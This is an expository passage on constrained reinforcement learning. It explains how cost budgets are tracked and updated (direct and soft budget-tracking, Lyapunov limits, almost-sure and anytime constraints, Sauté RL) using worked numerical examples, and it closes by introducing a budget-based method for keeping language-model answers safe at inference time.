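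V_C*(s) = expected discounted cost of the first n steps + γⁿ E[V_C*(sₙ)].

With bounded costs, the last term shrinks to zero as n grows, so V_C*(s) equals this policy's expected cost. The policy's feasible region is therefore S_P(δ) for every budget δ. For the ship, the policy takes the detour whether the budget is 3 or 5. It may earn little reward, since a ship can often minimize its costs by staying in harbour. But since its feasible region is the largest set for every budget, that set depends only on costs. This is why Brahmanage and Kumar can learn V_C* and Q_C* before they consider reward.

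For hard constraints, a learner can also reach the largest set by improving one policy repeatedly. In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) first identify the region that the current policy keeps safe. They then update the policy to increase reward inside the region without leaving it, and to reduce the danger of a violation outside it. The region therefore never shrinks. For deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the region grows to the persistent safety set.

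### Budget zero and small positive budgets

Suppose each violation has a cost of 1, as for the wall, and nothing else has a cost. Ganai and colleagues proved that zero expected cost means persistent safety, so if some action attains each minimum, S_P(0) is the persistent safety set. An action in A_P(s, 0) keeps the system in this set, so the lemma applies again at every later step with the same budget.

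Any positive budget δ allows violations that happen late enough. A single violation at step t has a discounted cost of γᵗ, which is within the budget if t ≥ ln δ / ln γ. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this threshold is about 458.2. A violation at step 458 has a discounted cost of 0.01002, which exceeds the budget, but one at step 459 has a cost of 0.00992 and is allowed. For a controller that acts ten times a second, step 459 is about 46 seconds away.

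The table gives the first step at which one certain violation fits within the budget.

| γ | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

With γ = 0.99, cutting the budget to a tenth delays the first permitted violation by only about 229 steps. Even a violation that never ends fits the budget if it starts late enough. If it starts at step t, its discounted cost is γᵗ/(1 − γ), which for γ = 0.99 falls below 0.01 at step 917. The budget also allows early violations if they are unlikely enough, such as a 1% chance of one at the next step.

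S_P(δ) can therefore contain dead ends when δ is positive. For example, the drone in the air with 458 units of charge will certainly run out of power at step 459, but with γ = 0.99 its state is in S_P(0.01). A designer who uses a small positive threshold to allow for errors in a learned V_C* should expect to admit such states. An agent may accept a late violation in exchange for more reward, though it has no reason to seek one otherwise.

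### An action now, but not at the next step

The lemma guarantees an admissible action only for the present state and budget. With a positive budget, that action can lead to a state where the same budget is too small. For the drone, continuing to fly is admissible with 458 units of charge and a budget of 0.01. One step later it has 457 units, and the unavoidable cost has risen to 0.01002 because the violation is one step closer. If the budget is still 0.01, the drone has no admissible action, even though it has not yet incurred any cost.

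A fixed budget can also be too generous. Suppose the ship leaves A with a budget of 3, incurs a cost of 1 for the detour, and at B can choose an action with a cost of 3 instead of 2. If the budget is still 3, both actions are admissible, but the one with the higher cost brings the total, as seen from A, to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which exceeds the original budget.

The controller must therefore choose the next budget as well as the next action. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2015) accordingly defines feasibility for an action paired with a set of thresholds, one for each possible next state. A pair is feasible only if meeting those thresholds at the next step ensures that the current state meets its own threshold.

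## How must the budget change so that the agent stays in the feasible region?

A fixed budget can become too small even though the agent has incurred no cost, as with the drone, or stay too large after the agent has incurred a lot, as with the ship. The controller therefore needs a rule for the next budget δ′. The next pair (s′, δ′) must lie in the feasible state subspace whichever admissible action the agent takes, so that the agent again has an admissible action. The total cost must also stay within the designer's initial threshold δ_init. Without this second requirement the problem would be trivial, because the rule could set an enormous budget at every step.

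### The budget as part of the state

Brahmanage and Kumar let the policy choose its action based on both the state s and the budget δ, instead of s alone. One function sets the initial budget, and another computes the next budget δ′ from s, a, s′ and δ. The rewards, costs and probabilities of moving from s to s′ stay the same.

A ship that used little of its budget to reach a junction can then act differently there from one that used a lot. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) uses the same device for problems with a fixed number of steps and an uncertain model. Its budget variable is the threshold minus the utility collected so far. With this variable in the state, the best action depends only on the present, so a program can work backwards from the last step as usual. However, the state space is larger. For example, a problem with 1,000 states and 100 budget levels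 has 100,000 state-budget pairs.

Adding the budget to the state doesn't by itself restrict the agent. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), software agents read their remaining budget of steps, tokens or API calls as part of the text they observe. After each turn, the system subtracts what the agent actually used, and the training reward depends on the share of the budget used. This encourages the agent to use less but doesn't rule out any action. Brahmanage and Kumar remove every action with Q_C*(s, a) > δ from the agent's options.

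### The direct update

The most obvious rule subtracts the latest cost and divides by the discount factor:

δ′ = (δ − c(s, a)) / γ

Brahmanage and Kumar call this direct budget-tracking, and it starts from δ₀ = δ_init. It divides by γ because each budget discounts future costs from its own time step. A cost at the next step is multiplied by γ in the current budget but counts in full in the next one. With γ = 0.9, an unspent budget of 0.9 covers a cost of 1 at the next step.

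For example, the ship at junction A has a budget of 3 and takes the detour, which costs 1. It arrives at B with a budget of (3 − 1)/0.9 ≈ 2.22, so the action that costs 2 is admissible there but the one that costs 3 is not. Both would be admissible if the budget were fixed at 3.

The rule also solves the drone's problem. With γ = 0.99, 458 units of charge and a budget of 0.01, one zero-cost step raises the budget to 0.0101 and the unavoidable cost to 0.01002. Both grow by the same factor at every step, so flying on remains admissible until the battery runs out. By then the budget is about 1.008, just enough to cover the violation's cost of 1. The direct update enforces the discounted constraint exactly, so it allows late violations whenever the constraint does.

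### Why it works without chance

Brahmanage and Kumar prove two results about runs in which the dynamics are deterministic, the starting pair is feasible (V_C*(s₀) ≤ δ_init), and the agent takes only admissible actions.

1. *Every pair on the run is feasible.* An admissible action has Q_C*(s, a) ≤ δ. Since there is only one possible next state, Q_C*(s, a) = c(s, a) + γV_C*(s′). Solving for V_C*(s′) gives

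   V_C*(s′) = (Q_C*(s, a) − c(s, a))/γ ≤ (δ − c(s, a))/γ = δ′.

   The next pair is therefore feasible, and by the existence lemma it has an admissible action.

2. *The total cost stays within the initial budget.* The update rule can also be written as c(sₜ, aₜ) = δₜ − γδₜ₊₁. Multiply this by γᵗ and add up the first n steps. Every budget between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to

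   c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹c(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) = δ_init − γⁿδₙ.

By step 1, δₙ is at least V_C*(sₙ), so it is never negative. The discounted cost of the first n steps is therefore at most δ_init, for every n.

The ship's voyage fits the formula. After incurring a cost of 2 at B, the ship has a budget of about 0.247 left, and 3 − 0.81 × 0.247 = 2.8, which is the cost of the detour.

The rule also allows every deterministic policy that meets the threshold. Under such a policy, the budget is always at least the discounted cost still to come. That cost cannot be lower than Q_C*(sₜ, aₜ), so each action the policy takes is admissible. For deterministic policies in deterministic systems, restricting the actions is therefore equivalent to imposing the original constraint. The rule can still exclude random policies that meet the threshold, such as the ship's policy of taking the channel with probability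 1/6.

### Why it fails with chance

Let γ = 0.9, and suppose an action costs 1 and leads with equal probability to a lucky state with V_C* = 0 or an unlucky state with V_C* = 10. Then

Q_C*(s, a) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) = 5.5.

With a budget of 5.5, the action is admissible. The direct update then leaves a budget of (5.5 − 1)/0.9 = 5, whichever state comes next. In the unlucky state, every policy has a cost of at least 10, so the agent has no admissible action.

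Step 1 of the proof fails here because Q_C* contains the average of V_C* over the possible next states, but the agent reaches only one of them. If V_C* in that state is above the average, a budget that covers the average may be too small.

Brahmanage and Kumar point out that falling back on the lowest-cost policy whenever the controller finds no admissible action does not ensure that the constraint holds. Suppose the lucky state offers a high-reward action that costs 5 and ends the run. The direct update permits this action because the budget there is 5. The expected total cost is then 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10) = 7.75, well above the original budget of 5.5. That budget was just large enough for an agent that incurs no cost in the lucky state, but the direct update doesn't take this into account.

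A larger initial budget would help only if it fully covered the unlucky outcome, rather than the average one. The direct update leaves a budget of at least 10 in the unlucky state only if δ_init ≥ 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

### The soft update

Brahmanage and Kumar therefore replace the rule with what they call soft budget-tracking:

δ′ = V_C*(s′) + (δ − Q_C*(s, a)) / γ

The slack, δ − Q_C*(s, a), is the part of the budget that the agent would not need if it kept cost to a minimum after this action. The rule sets the budget at each next state s′ to the minimum needed from there, V_C*(s′), plus the slack, divided by γ to convert it to the next step's terms.

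In the example, the slack is 5.5 − 5.5 = 0, so the new budgets are 0 in the lucky state and 10 in the unlucky one. With an initial budget of 6.4, the slack is 0.9, which becomes 1 at the next step.

| Initial budget | Rule | Lucky state (needs 0) | Unlucky state (needs 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Direct | 5 | 5, no admissible action |
| 5.5 | Soft | 0 | 10 |
| 6.4 | Direct | 6 | 6, no admissible action |
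| 6.4 | Soft | 1 | 11 |

If there is only one possible next state, then Q_C*(s, a) − c(s, a) = γV_C*(s′), and the soft update is the same as the direct one.

The starting state can be random too, so the first budget follows the same pattern:

δ₀ = V_C*(s₀) + δ_init − E[V_C*(s₀)],

where the average runs over the possible starting states. Suppose the ship starts half the time at A, where it needs 2.8, and half the time in a harbour, where it needs nothing. The average need is 1.4. With a threshold of 2, the slack is 0.6, so the ship gets a budget of 3.4 at A and 0.6 in the harbour, which average to 2. If it got 2 in both places, it would have no admissible action at A, although some policies meet the threshold on average.

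The theorem assumes that δ_init is at least the average need, since otherwise no policy could meet the constraint. Under this assumption, an agent that takes only admissible actions under the soft update never leaves the feasible state subspace. Its expected future cost from any feasible pair (s, δ) is at most δ, and its expected total cost is at most δ_init.

1. *The run starts and stays in the feasible subspace.* By assumption the initial slack is at least zero, so δ₀ ≥ V_C*(s₀). An admissible action has δ − Q_C*(s, a) ≥ 0, so δ′ ≥ V_C*(s′) for every possible next state.

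2. *The budgets balance on average.* Inserting the soft update gives

   c(s, a) + γE[δ′] = c(s, a) + γE[V_C*(s′)] + δ − Q_C*(s, a) = δ,

   because the first two terms on the right add up to Q_C*(s, a). The cost of this step plus the discounted average of the next budgets is exactly the present budget.

3. *The expected cost from (s, δ) is at most δ.* This holds for one step, because c(s, a) ≤ Q_C*(s, a) ≤ δ. Suppose it holds for n steps from every feasible pair. The expected cost of n + 1 steps is then at most c(s, a) + γE[δ′], which equals δ by step 2. So it holds for every n, and with bounded costs also in the limit.

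4. *The threshold holds overall.* The expected total cost is at most the average of the initial budgets, and this average is δ_init.

(Brahmanage and Kumar write the bound in step 3 for every first action, but it holds only for admissible ones. An action that costs 20 at once cannot fit a budget of 5. The theorem is unaffected, because the policy takes no other actions.)

### What the guarantee is worth

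The first part of the theorem is much weaker than the invariance of the persistent safety set, which it resembles. With hard constraints, the set is fixed and the agent must act to stay in it. Here, the rule adjusts the budget to the next state. It never sets δ′ below V_C*(s′), so the next pair is feasible by construction.

This property alone does not make a rule useful. A rule that set δ′ = V_C*(s′) + 1 at every step would always leave the agent an admissible action, but it would also let the agent incur 1 more in cost than necessary at every step, whatever it had incurred before. With γ = 0.9, the discounted excess could reach 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The soft update prevents this because the budgets balance in step 2. An agent that uses up its slack has none left at the next step and must keep its cost as low as possible for the rest of the run.

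The main result is therefore the bound on expected cost, which holds for every policy that takes only admissible actions. A learning algorithm can search these policies for the one with the highest reward without estimating the cost of each. The set of admissible actions also stays fixed during the search, whereas with Lagrange multipliers the cost penalty and the policy change together, which can make training unstable.

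The bound does little to limit the cost of a single run. In the example, the agent in the unlucky state still incurs a cost of 10. Counted from the start, that run costs 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, almost twice the threshold of 5.5. The soft update raises the budget from 5.5 to 10 in the unlucky state to cover this cost, and sets it to zero in the lucky state to compensate. Reading δ as money left in an account is misleading, because the budget can rise even after the agent incurs a large cost.

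The starting budgets also meet the designer's threshold only on average. The ship at A gets a budget of 3.4, above the threshold of 2, because voyages from the harbour have lower costs. Ma and colleagues objected to averaging over starting states because it allows this. The soft update satisfies the standard CMDP constraint, which uses this average, so it has the same weakness.

When there are several kinds of cost, Brahmanage and Kumar update each budget separately. Each budget is then at least the minimum for its own cost, but the agent can still lack an admissible action, as in the earlier example with fuel and noise.

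### Policies that the rule excludes

The soft update can also forbid policies that meet the original constraint. Let γ = 0.9 and δ = 4.5. The first step has zero cost and leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. In either state, the agent can end the run with zero cost or take an action that earns reward but has a cost of 10. So V_C* = 0 in both states, and Q_C* = 0 for the first step.

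A policy that takes the option in Y but not in X has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, which equals the threshold. But the soft update gives both states a budget of 4.5/0.9 = 5. The option costs 10, so it is not allowed in either state. The agent therefore incurs no cost and earns none of the profit, although the constraint allows an expected cost of 4.5.

This loss arises because the soft update gives every possible next state the same slack. To take the option in Y, the agent would need all the slack there and none in X. The ship's earlier loss arose because the rule checks each action on its own, which isn't the cause here because this policy doesn't choose at random.

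The proof doesn't require equal slack. It uses only two facts about the new budgets, which may differ from one next state to another:

- δ′(s′) ≥ V_C*(s′) for every possible next state, and
- c(s, a) + γE[δ′(s′)] ≤ δ.

Any rule that meets both conditions keeps the expected cost within the threshold. In the example, budgets of 0 in X and 10 in Y meet them and make the option in Y admissible. However, dividing the slack well requires knowing in which states a larger budget would increase reward. The soft update doesn't use this information, so it can be a fixed formula computed from costs alone.

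Other methods let the agent choose the next budget. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) builds on a framework that Boutilier and Lu introduced in 2016 so that designers could change the budget after training. Its policy outputs an action together with the next budget. The limit applies to the average cost over the policy's random choice of action, not to each action separately. If one choice costs less than the budget and another costs more, the policy mixes them so that the average equals the budget. For the ship with a budget of 3, the policy chooses the channel with probability (3 − 2.8)/(4 − 2.8) = 1/6, but the soft update forbids this mixture.

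This freedom makes the problem harder to solve. Carrara and colleagues prove that, with two or more actions, their Bellman operator is not a contraction and can enlarge the difference between two estimates by any factor. A small error in an estimated cost can move an action from just inside the budget to just outside, which can change the estimated reward a lot. Without the contraction property, they cannot guarantee that the iteration converges or that its solution is unique, although it did converge in their experiments on simulated dialogue and driving.

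In Carrara and colleagues' model, the next budget also doesn't depend on which state follows, because the policy chooses it with the action, before the outcome is known. In the example with the lucky and the unlucky state, a next budget of 10 would cover the unlucky state but would also let the agent spend 10 in the lucky one. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) adds demands on future value to the states and lets each action include further demands for the states that follow. Its algorithm rounds the demands to find near-optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time, with a provable limit on the error. Even for constraints on expected cost, finding good deterministic policies is much harder than finding good randomized ones.

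How much reward the soft update loses depends on the problem. Brahmanage and Kumar compared it with the exact optimum in a small grid world, where an agent walks to a goal and sometimes moves in the wrong direction. They varied the probability of a wrong move and used two budget levels. The soft update kept the cost within the threshold whenever this was possible and earned slightly less reward than the optimum. The gap closed as the moves became more reliable. But the loss can be much larger when a high-cost option is profitable in only some of the next states. In the example with X and Y, it is the entire profit.

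### From the formula to a program

A tabular solver can store only finitely many budgets, so Brahmanage and Kumar divide the range into bins and round each new budget to the nearest one. Rounding down can leave the agent with no admissible action. For example, if the unlucky state needs a budget of 10 and the bins lie at multiples of 3, its budget becomes 9, which is too small. They therefore also compute the lowest-cost policy for state-budget pairs outside the feasible subspace and use it there. Rounding up permits more cost than the threshold allows. Finer bins reduce both errors but enlarge the table.

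In their benchmark tests, they train with the direct or the soft update but use a third rule when the trained policy runs. These tests limit the undiscounted cost of an episode with at most H steps. If the agent has incurred a total cost of C by step t, its budget is

δ = (δ_init − C)/(H − t) × (1 − γᴴ⁻ᵗ)/(1 − γ).

The first factor divides the remaining allowance evenly over the remaining steps, and the second converts this constant amount per step into a discounted sum. With an allowance of 10, 100 steps to go and γ = 0.99, the budget is 0.1 × 63.4 = 6.34.

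Like the direct update, this rule follows the cost the agent actually incurred. An unlucky agent therefore gets a smaller budget, whereas the soft update would give it a larger one. A user may well want this, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The benchmark results are thus evidence about trained networks combined with this rule and don't test the theorem.

### The Lyapunov method

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) also turns one overall constraint into a condition at each state, but it sets each state's limit in advance instead of updating a budget during the run. In control theory, a Lyapunov function measures something like the energy of a system that keeps losing energy. In this paper, the Lyapunov function L(s) is an upper limit on the expected cost from state s onwards.

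The method starts from a baseline policy that already meets the threshold, such as the policy with the lowest cost. L is never negative, is zero once the run has ended, and is at most δ_init in the starting state. The baseline must also satisfy the following condition in every state:

L(s) ≥ average over the policy's actions of { c(s, a) + γE[L(s′)] }

(Chow and colleagues leave out γ because their runs end after a limited number of steps.) The agent may then use any policy that satisfies the same condition. Applying the condition n times shows that L(s) is at least the expected cost of the first n steps plus γⁿE[L(sₙ)]. The last term is never negative, so L(s) is an upper bound on the expected cost over any number of steps. This bound is at most δ_init in the starting state.

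Step 3 of the soft update's proof is also a Lyapunov argument, applied to pairs of state and budget. Under the soft update, the present budget equals the cost of the step plus the discounted average of the next budgets, so the function L(s, δ) = δ satisfies the Lyapunov condition for every admissible action.

The condition averages over actions, so Chow and colleagues' method allows random policies. With limits of 3 at A and 2 at B, the ship may take the channel with probability 1/6, because (1/6) × 4 + (5/6) × (1 + 0.9 × 2) = 3.

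The main difficulty for Chow and colleagues is choosing L. The baseline's expected cost satisfies all the requirements but leaves no room for additional cost. They therefore add an artificial cost ε(s) ≥ 0 to each state and let L be the baseline's expected total of real and artificial costs. The larger ε is, the more policies the condition allows. The expected total of the artificial costs can't exceed the slack, which is δ_init minus the baseline's expected real cost.

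There are two ways to place ε. The first maximizes the sum of ε over all states, which puts the whole amount in the state that the baseline visits least, because an artificial cost there adds least to the expected total. The second gives every state the same ε.

In the example with X and Y, this choice greatly affects ε. If the baseline never takes the option, the slack is 4.5. The baseline's discounted visit counts are 1 for the starting state and 0.45 each for X and Y. Placing all the slack in X gives ε = 4.5/0.45 = 10 there, and placing it all in Y gives the same value in Y. Spreading it evenly gives ε = 4.5/1.9 ≈ 2.37 in all three states.

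| How the slack is divided | Limit in X | Limit in Y | Cost-10 option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft update | 5 | 5 | forbidden in both |
| Lyapunov, all in X | 10 | 0 | allowed in X only |
| Lyapunov, all in Y | 0 | 10 | allowed in Y only |
| Lyapunov, spread evenly | 2.37 | 2.37 | allowed in each with probability up to 0.237 |

Placing all the slack in one state allows a policy that the soft update excludes. But the procedure chooses the state by how often the baseline visits it, without considering the reward. The baseline visits X and Y equally often here, so the procedure may choose X even if the option earns far more in Y.

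Chow and colleagues improve the policy in rounds, using each new policy as the baseline for the next. They prove that every policy meets the threshold and that none has a lower return than the one before, but they don't guarantee that the last one is optimal. If the first round places all the slack in X, the new baseline takes the option there and already has a cost of 4.5. No slack is left, so no later round can shift that part of the budget to Y. If the slack is spread evenly instead, repeated rounds raise both limits towards 5, and the policy ends up taking the option half the time in each state.

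They also prove that one choice of ε always leaves an optimal policy among those allowed, provided the baseline is close enough to an optimal policy. Checking that the baseline is close enough requires estimating its distance to a policy that isn't yet known, which they acknowledge is difficult.

In the planning test, an agent crossed a grid of 625 cells, with obstacles in anywhere from none to half of them. Each obstacle it passed through added a constraint cost of 1, and the limit on the total was 5. Repeated policy improvement kept the expected cost within the limit at every density and earned good returns. A Lagrange-multiplier method earned near-optimal returns in most settings but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser. Simpler methods that replace the overall limit with a fixed condition at each step stayed within the limit but hardly improved on the cautious baseline.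 The planner knew the dynamics in this test. If it has to learn them, the limits depend on estimated costs and run lengths, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

The choice between the two methods depends partly on what the designer already has. The Lyapunov method needs a policy that already meets the threshold, and it needs new limits whenever the threshold changes. The soft update needs accurate values of V_C* and Q_C*, but the same values work for every threshold. Its limit can also depend on the run so far, whereas L(s) is the same however the agent reached s.

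## What if the budget must hold on every run?

The soft update and the Lyapunov method both keep the average cost within the budget, but an unlucky run can still cost far more. For some budgets, such as the fuel in a tank or the number of knocks a machine can survive, every single run counts. A designer can make three different promises about the total cost of a run:

- **On average:** the expected cost is at most δ.
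- **With a stated probability:** the cost stays within δ with probability at least 1 − ε.
- **Almost surely:** the cost stays within δ with probability one.

The last promise implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose the budget is 3, there is no discounting, and the required probability is 95%.

| Cost of a run | Average cost | Runs within the budget | Promises kept |
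|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 100% | all three |
| 0 in nine runs out of ten, otherwise 20 | 2 | 90% | average only |
| 2 in 99 runs out of 100, otherwise 500 | 6.98 | 99% | probability only |

A limit on the average cost only weakly limits the cost of any single run. Since costs are never negative, at most one run in ten can cost ten times the limit or more.

### The remaining budget as memory

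Three years before their work on safety critics, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, studied budgets that must hold on every run. Each cost is either 0 or 1, and they call a cost of 1 a unit of damage. The agent must maximise its expected total reward without ever taking more than δ units of damage in a run. There are finitely many states and actions, and every run eventually ends.

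The paper's first result is that a policy that looks only at the current state can be far from optimal. In the example, the agent can go left, which earns a reward of 1, causes one unit of damage and returns it to the same place, or go right, which ends the run. The best plan is to go left δ times and then right. A policy that ignores past damage must go left with the same probability p every time, so it exceeds the budget with probability p^(δ + 1), which is zero only if p is zero. The only safe policy without memory therefore goes right at once and earns nothing.

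The agent can track its remaining budget instead of remembering its whole history. This budget starts at the designer's limit and falls by one with each unit of damage. Castellano and colleagues prove that policies based on the state and the remaining budget can earn as much reward as any safe policy that uses the full history.

In the left-right example with an almost-sure budget of 5, the agent with memory took exactly 5 units of damage in every run. The best agent under an average limit c goes left with probability c/(1 + c), and its damage varied widely. For c = 5 this probability is 5/6, so the agent goes right immediately in one run out of six and takes more than 5 units of damage in about one run out of three. Both agents earn 5 on average.

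In a second version, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. The agent with memory earned at least 5 in every run. With c = 5, both agents earn 5/0.6 ≈ 8.3 on average, but the agent with the average limit earns nothing in about 11% of runs. The almost-sure budget doesn't reduce average reward in either version because the example has only one state where damage and reward occur together. On other problems, an average limit can allow more reward.

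### The smallest budget that is enough

To find the admissible actions, Castellano and colleagues define the minimal budget k*(s, a). It is the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and then, by choosing well, be certain never to exceed it. It satisfies

k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ c(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ],

where c(s, a, s′) is 1 if damage can occur on the way to s′, and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses the best next action, but only after chance has chosen the worst next state. This has the same form as the earlier game against disturbances. Q_C* would average over the next states, whereas k* takes the maximum, so in the earlier example with needs of 0 or 10 the agent must have the full 10 in reserve.

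Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can take a gravel track, which always dents it once, or a smooth ramp, where it has a 1% chance of sliding into a ditch. Climbing out of the ditch takes three steps, and each step dents the robot once. The ramp causes 0.03 dents on average and the track causes 1. But k* is 3 for the ramp and 1 for the track, so a robot with a budget of one or two dents must take the track.

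A program can compute k* by starting with zero everywhere and applying the recursion until nothing changes.

| Round | In the ditch | Ramp | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

After n rounds, each entry is the damage the agent must be prepared for in the next n steps. Stopping early therefore makes actions look safer than they are, just as it does with the deletion method. For example, after round 1 the ramp seems free of risk because the junction's entry does not yet include the damage from the ditch.

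The starting values matter because the recursion has many solutions. Adding the same whole number to every entry of a solution gives another solution. If a program started every entry at 5 in the left-right example, it would settle at 6 for left and 5 for right, and would prevent an agent with a budget of 4 from even ending the run. Castellano and colleagues prove that the iteration from zero converges to k*, the smallest solution.

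Their main theorem is that a policy keeps the budget almost surely if and only if it never takes an action with k*(s, a) above the remaining budget. If k*(s, a) ≤ δ, the recursion gives c + min k*(s′, a′) ≤ δ for every possible next state s′, so at least one action there fits within the remaining budget δ − c. Unlike with expected costs, subtracting c from the budget works even under random dynamics, because k* already covers the worst outcome. This condition also excludes no safe policy, whereas the soft update can exclude policies that meet its constraint.

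When the remaining budget is zero, the states with an admissible action form the persistent safety set for the constraint "no damage". Larger budgets give larger sets, as they did for expected costs.

An almost-sure budget can be impossible to keep even when the average damage is small. Suppose each attempt to climb out of the ditch causes a dent and succeeds half the time. The robot then takes two dents on average, but no finite budget covers every run, so k* is infinite. In the program, the entry for the ditch would rise by one in every round. A designer who needs this robot to use the ramp has to accept one of the weaker promises.

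### Learning which outcomes are possible

The recursion uses only the list of possible outcomes, so a learner doesn't have to estimate their probabilities. Castellano and colleagues assume a simulator that can start from any state, and that every possible outcome has a probability of at least μ. If the learner tries each action in each state at least

(1/μ) ln(2|S|²|A|/β)

times, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, it sees every possible outcome with probability at least 1 − β, and its k* is then exactly right. For 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.01 and β = 0.01, this takes about 1,590 trials per state and action. The number doesn't grow with the length of a run, unlike the usual bounds for learning a policy that earns nearly the highest reward.

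But rare outcomes take many trials to find. If the least likely outcome has a probability of one in a million, the same formula requires about 16 million trials per state and action. A learner that misses the ditch will give the ramp a minimal budget of zero, and it can't detect the mistake from its data.

### When costs come in any size

If every cost is 0 or 1, the remaining budget can take only a few values. When costs vary in size, as fuel use and repair bills do, the number of possible totals can become very large. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) allows costs of any size, including negative ones, and requires the running total to stay within the budget at every step of an H-step run. This is the same as limiting the final total if costs can't be negative, but it is stricter if they can, as when refuelling counts as a negative cost. A car with a 50-litre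 tank can't burn 60 litres and then take on 40, even though the final total would be only 20.

When the budget must hold on every run, the agent never needs a random policy. If a random policy always stays within the budget, every choice it might make is safe, so the agent can pick the best of them each time. Under an average limit, however, the ship earned more by choosing the channel with probability one in six.

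Finding the best policy is nonetheless NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. McMahan and Zhu prove this with the knapsack problem, in which a hiker chooses items of different values and weights for a bag of limited capacity. At step i the agent either takes item i, which earns its value and uses up budget equal to its weight, or leaves it. This problem has one state, two actions and no randomness. The minimal budgets are also trivial, since taking an item needs its weight and leaving it needs nothing. The hiker can use them to see which items still fit, but finding the most valuable combination remains hard.

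The problem gets harder as the costs are specified more precisely. Fifty items allow about 10¹⁵ selections. If each weight is a whole number up to 100, the total is a whole number up to 5,000, so a program can work through every combination of step and running total. If the weights have fifteen digits, almost every selection may have a different total. McMahan and Zhu's exact algorithm is therefore efficient when the number of digits in the costs grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

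The program works forwards from the start, listing the totals that can be reached, and allows an action if it cannot break the budget at that step. This list can contain dead ends, because an action that fits the budget now may lead to a state where every action exceeds it. A second pass, backwards from the last step, gives these dead ends a value of minus infinity. If an action that uses none of the budget is always available, as it is for the hiker, there are no dead ends and checking each step on its own is enough.

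With two or more budgets, finding any policy that stays within all of them is NP-hard, however low its reward. Suppose a dispatcher must load parcels one by one onto two lorries, each of which can carry at most half the total weight. Each lorry's load is a cost with its own budget, and deciding whether the parcels fit is a known NP-hard problem.

Allowing a small overspend helps. For any ε > 0, McMahan and Zhu can efficiently find a policy that earns at least as much as the best strictly safe one and never exceeds the budget by more than ε, or by more than a fraction ε of the budget. The largest single cost must be bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem, or by the size of the budget. The method rounds running totals of cost down so that few different ones remain. If rounding drops at most ε/100 of cost at each of 100 steps, it drops at most ε over the whole run. This is probably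 good enough for a repair bill, but a vehicle can't use more fuel than its tank holds. In that case the designer can keep strictly to the budget and accept a weaker guarantee on reward.

### Putting a price on overspending

When states are continuous, a table of k* or of running totals can't list them all. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an ordinary learning algorithm and changes only the state and the reward. It adds the remaining budget δ to the state and updates it directly with δ′ = (δ − c)/γ. The agent receives its usual reward while the budget is at least zero, and a penalty of n at every step once the budget is negative.

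If n were infinite, any policy with any chance of overspending would have an infinitely bad expected result. Sootla and colleagues therefore prove that if the best policy has a finite result, it keeps the budget almost surely. A finite result is possible only if some policy keeps the budget from the starting state. If none does, all policies are equally bad and the theorem does not apply.

In practice n must be finite, which no longer guarantees that every run stays within the budget. Suppose overspending brings a penalty of 200, and a shortcut earns 1 more but leads to overspending in one run out of a thousand. The expected penalty is 0.2, so the agent takes the shortcut. Under standard continuity assumptions, the optimal values converge to those of the infinite penalty as n grows, but Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may sometimes remain a poor approximation. Very large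 penalties also disrupt training. On a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over the budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 caused new overruns.

They tested each trained policy on 100 runs, with five training repetitions for every method. On a pendulum that had to swing up with a budget of 30, three standard algorithms modified in this way kept every test run within the budget, while versions with Lagrange multipliers did not. On the double pendulum, the other methods met the limit only on average, using little of the budget from some starting positions and far too much from others. In the harder Safety Gym tasks, where a robot has to reach a goal and avoid forbidden zones, a few runs of the modified algorithm still went over. Even when all 100 runs stay within the budget, the true violation rate could still be about 3%, so these results are better evidence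 that violations are rare than that the budget holds almost surely. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

An experiment by Sootla and colleagues confirms the point of the left-right example. On the double pendulum, an agent that couldn't see its remaining budget left much of it unused and performed considerably worse. On the swing-up task, hiding the budget made little difference, because all runs started from almost the same position and the remaining budget at any given moment was similar across runs.

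Since the budget is part of the state, one policy can work for several budgets. A policy trained on a budget of 60 did about as well on budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained on those budgets, except for a few runs that exceeded the budget. Training on random budgets between 5 and 100 made the policy safer on the new budgets.

### A budget for a language model's answer

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same construction to text. The state is the prompt and the answer so far, and an action adds the next token (a word or part of a word). A separate model scores the text for harmfulness as it grows, and these scores use up a budget. The paper's system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and only chooses among continuations that the language model proposes.

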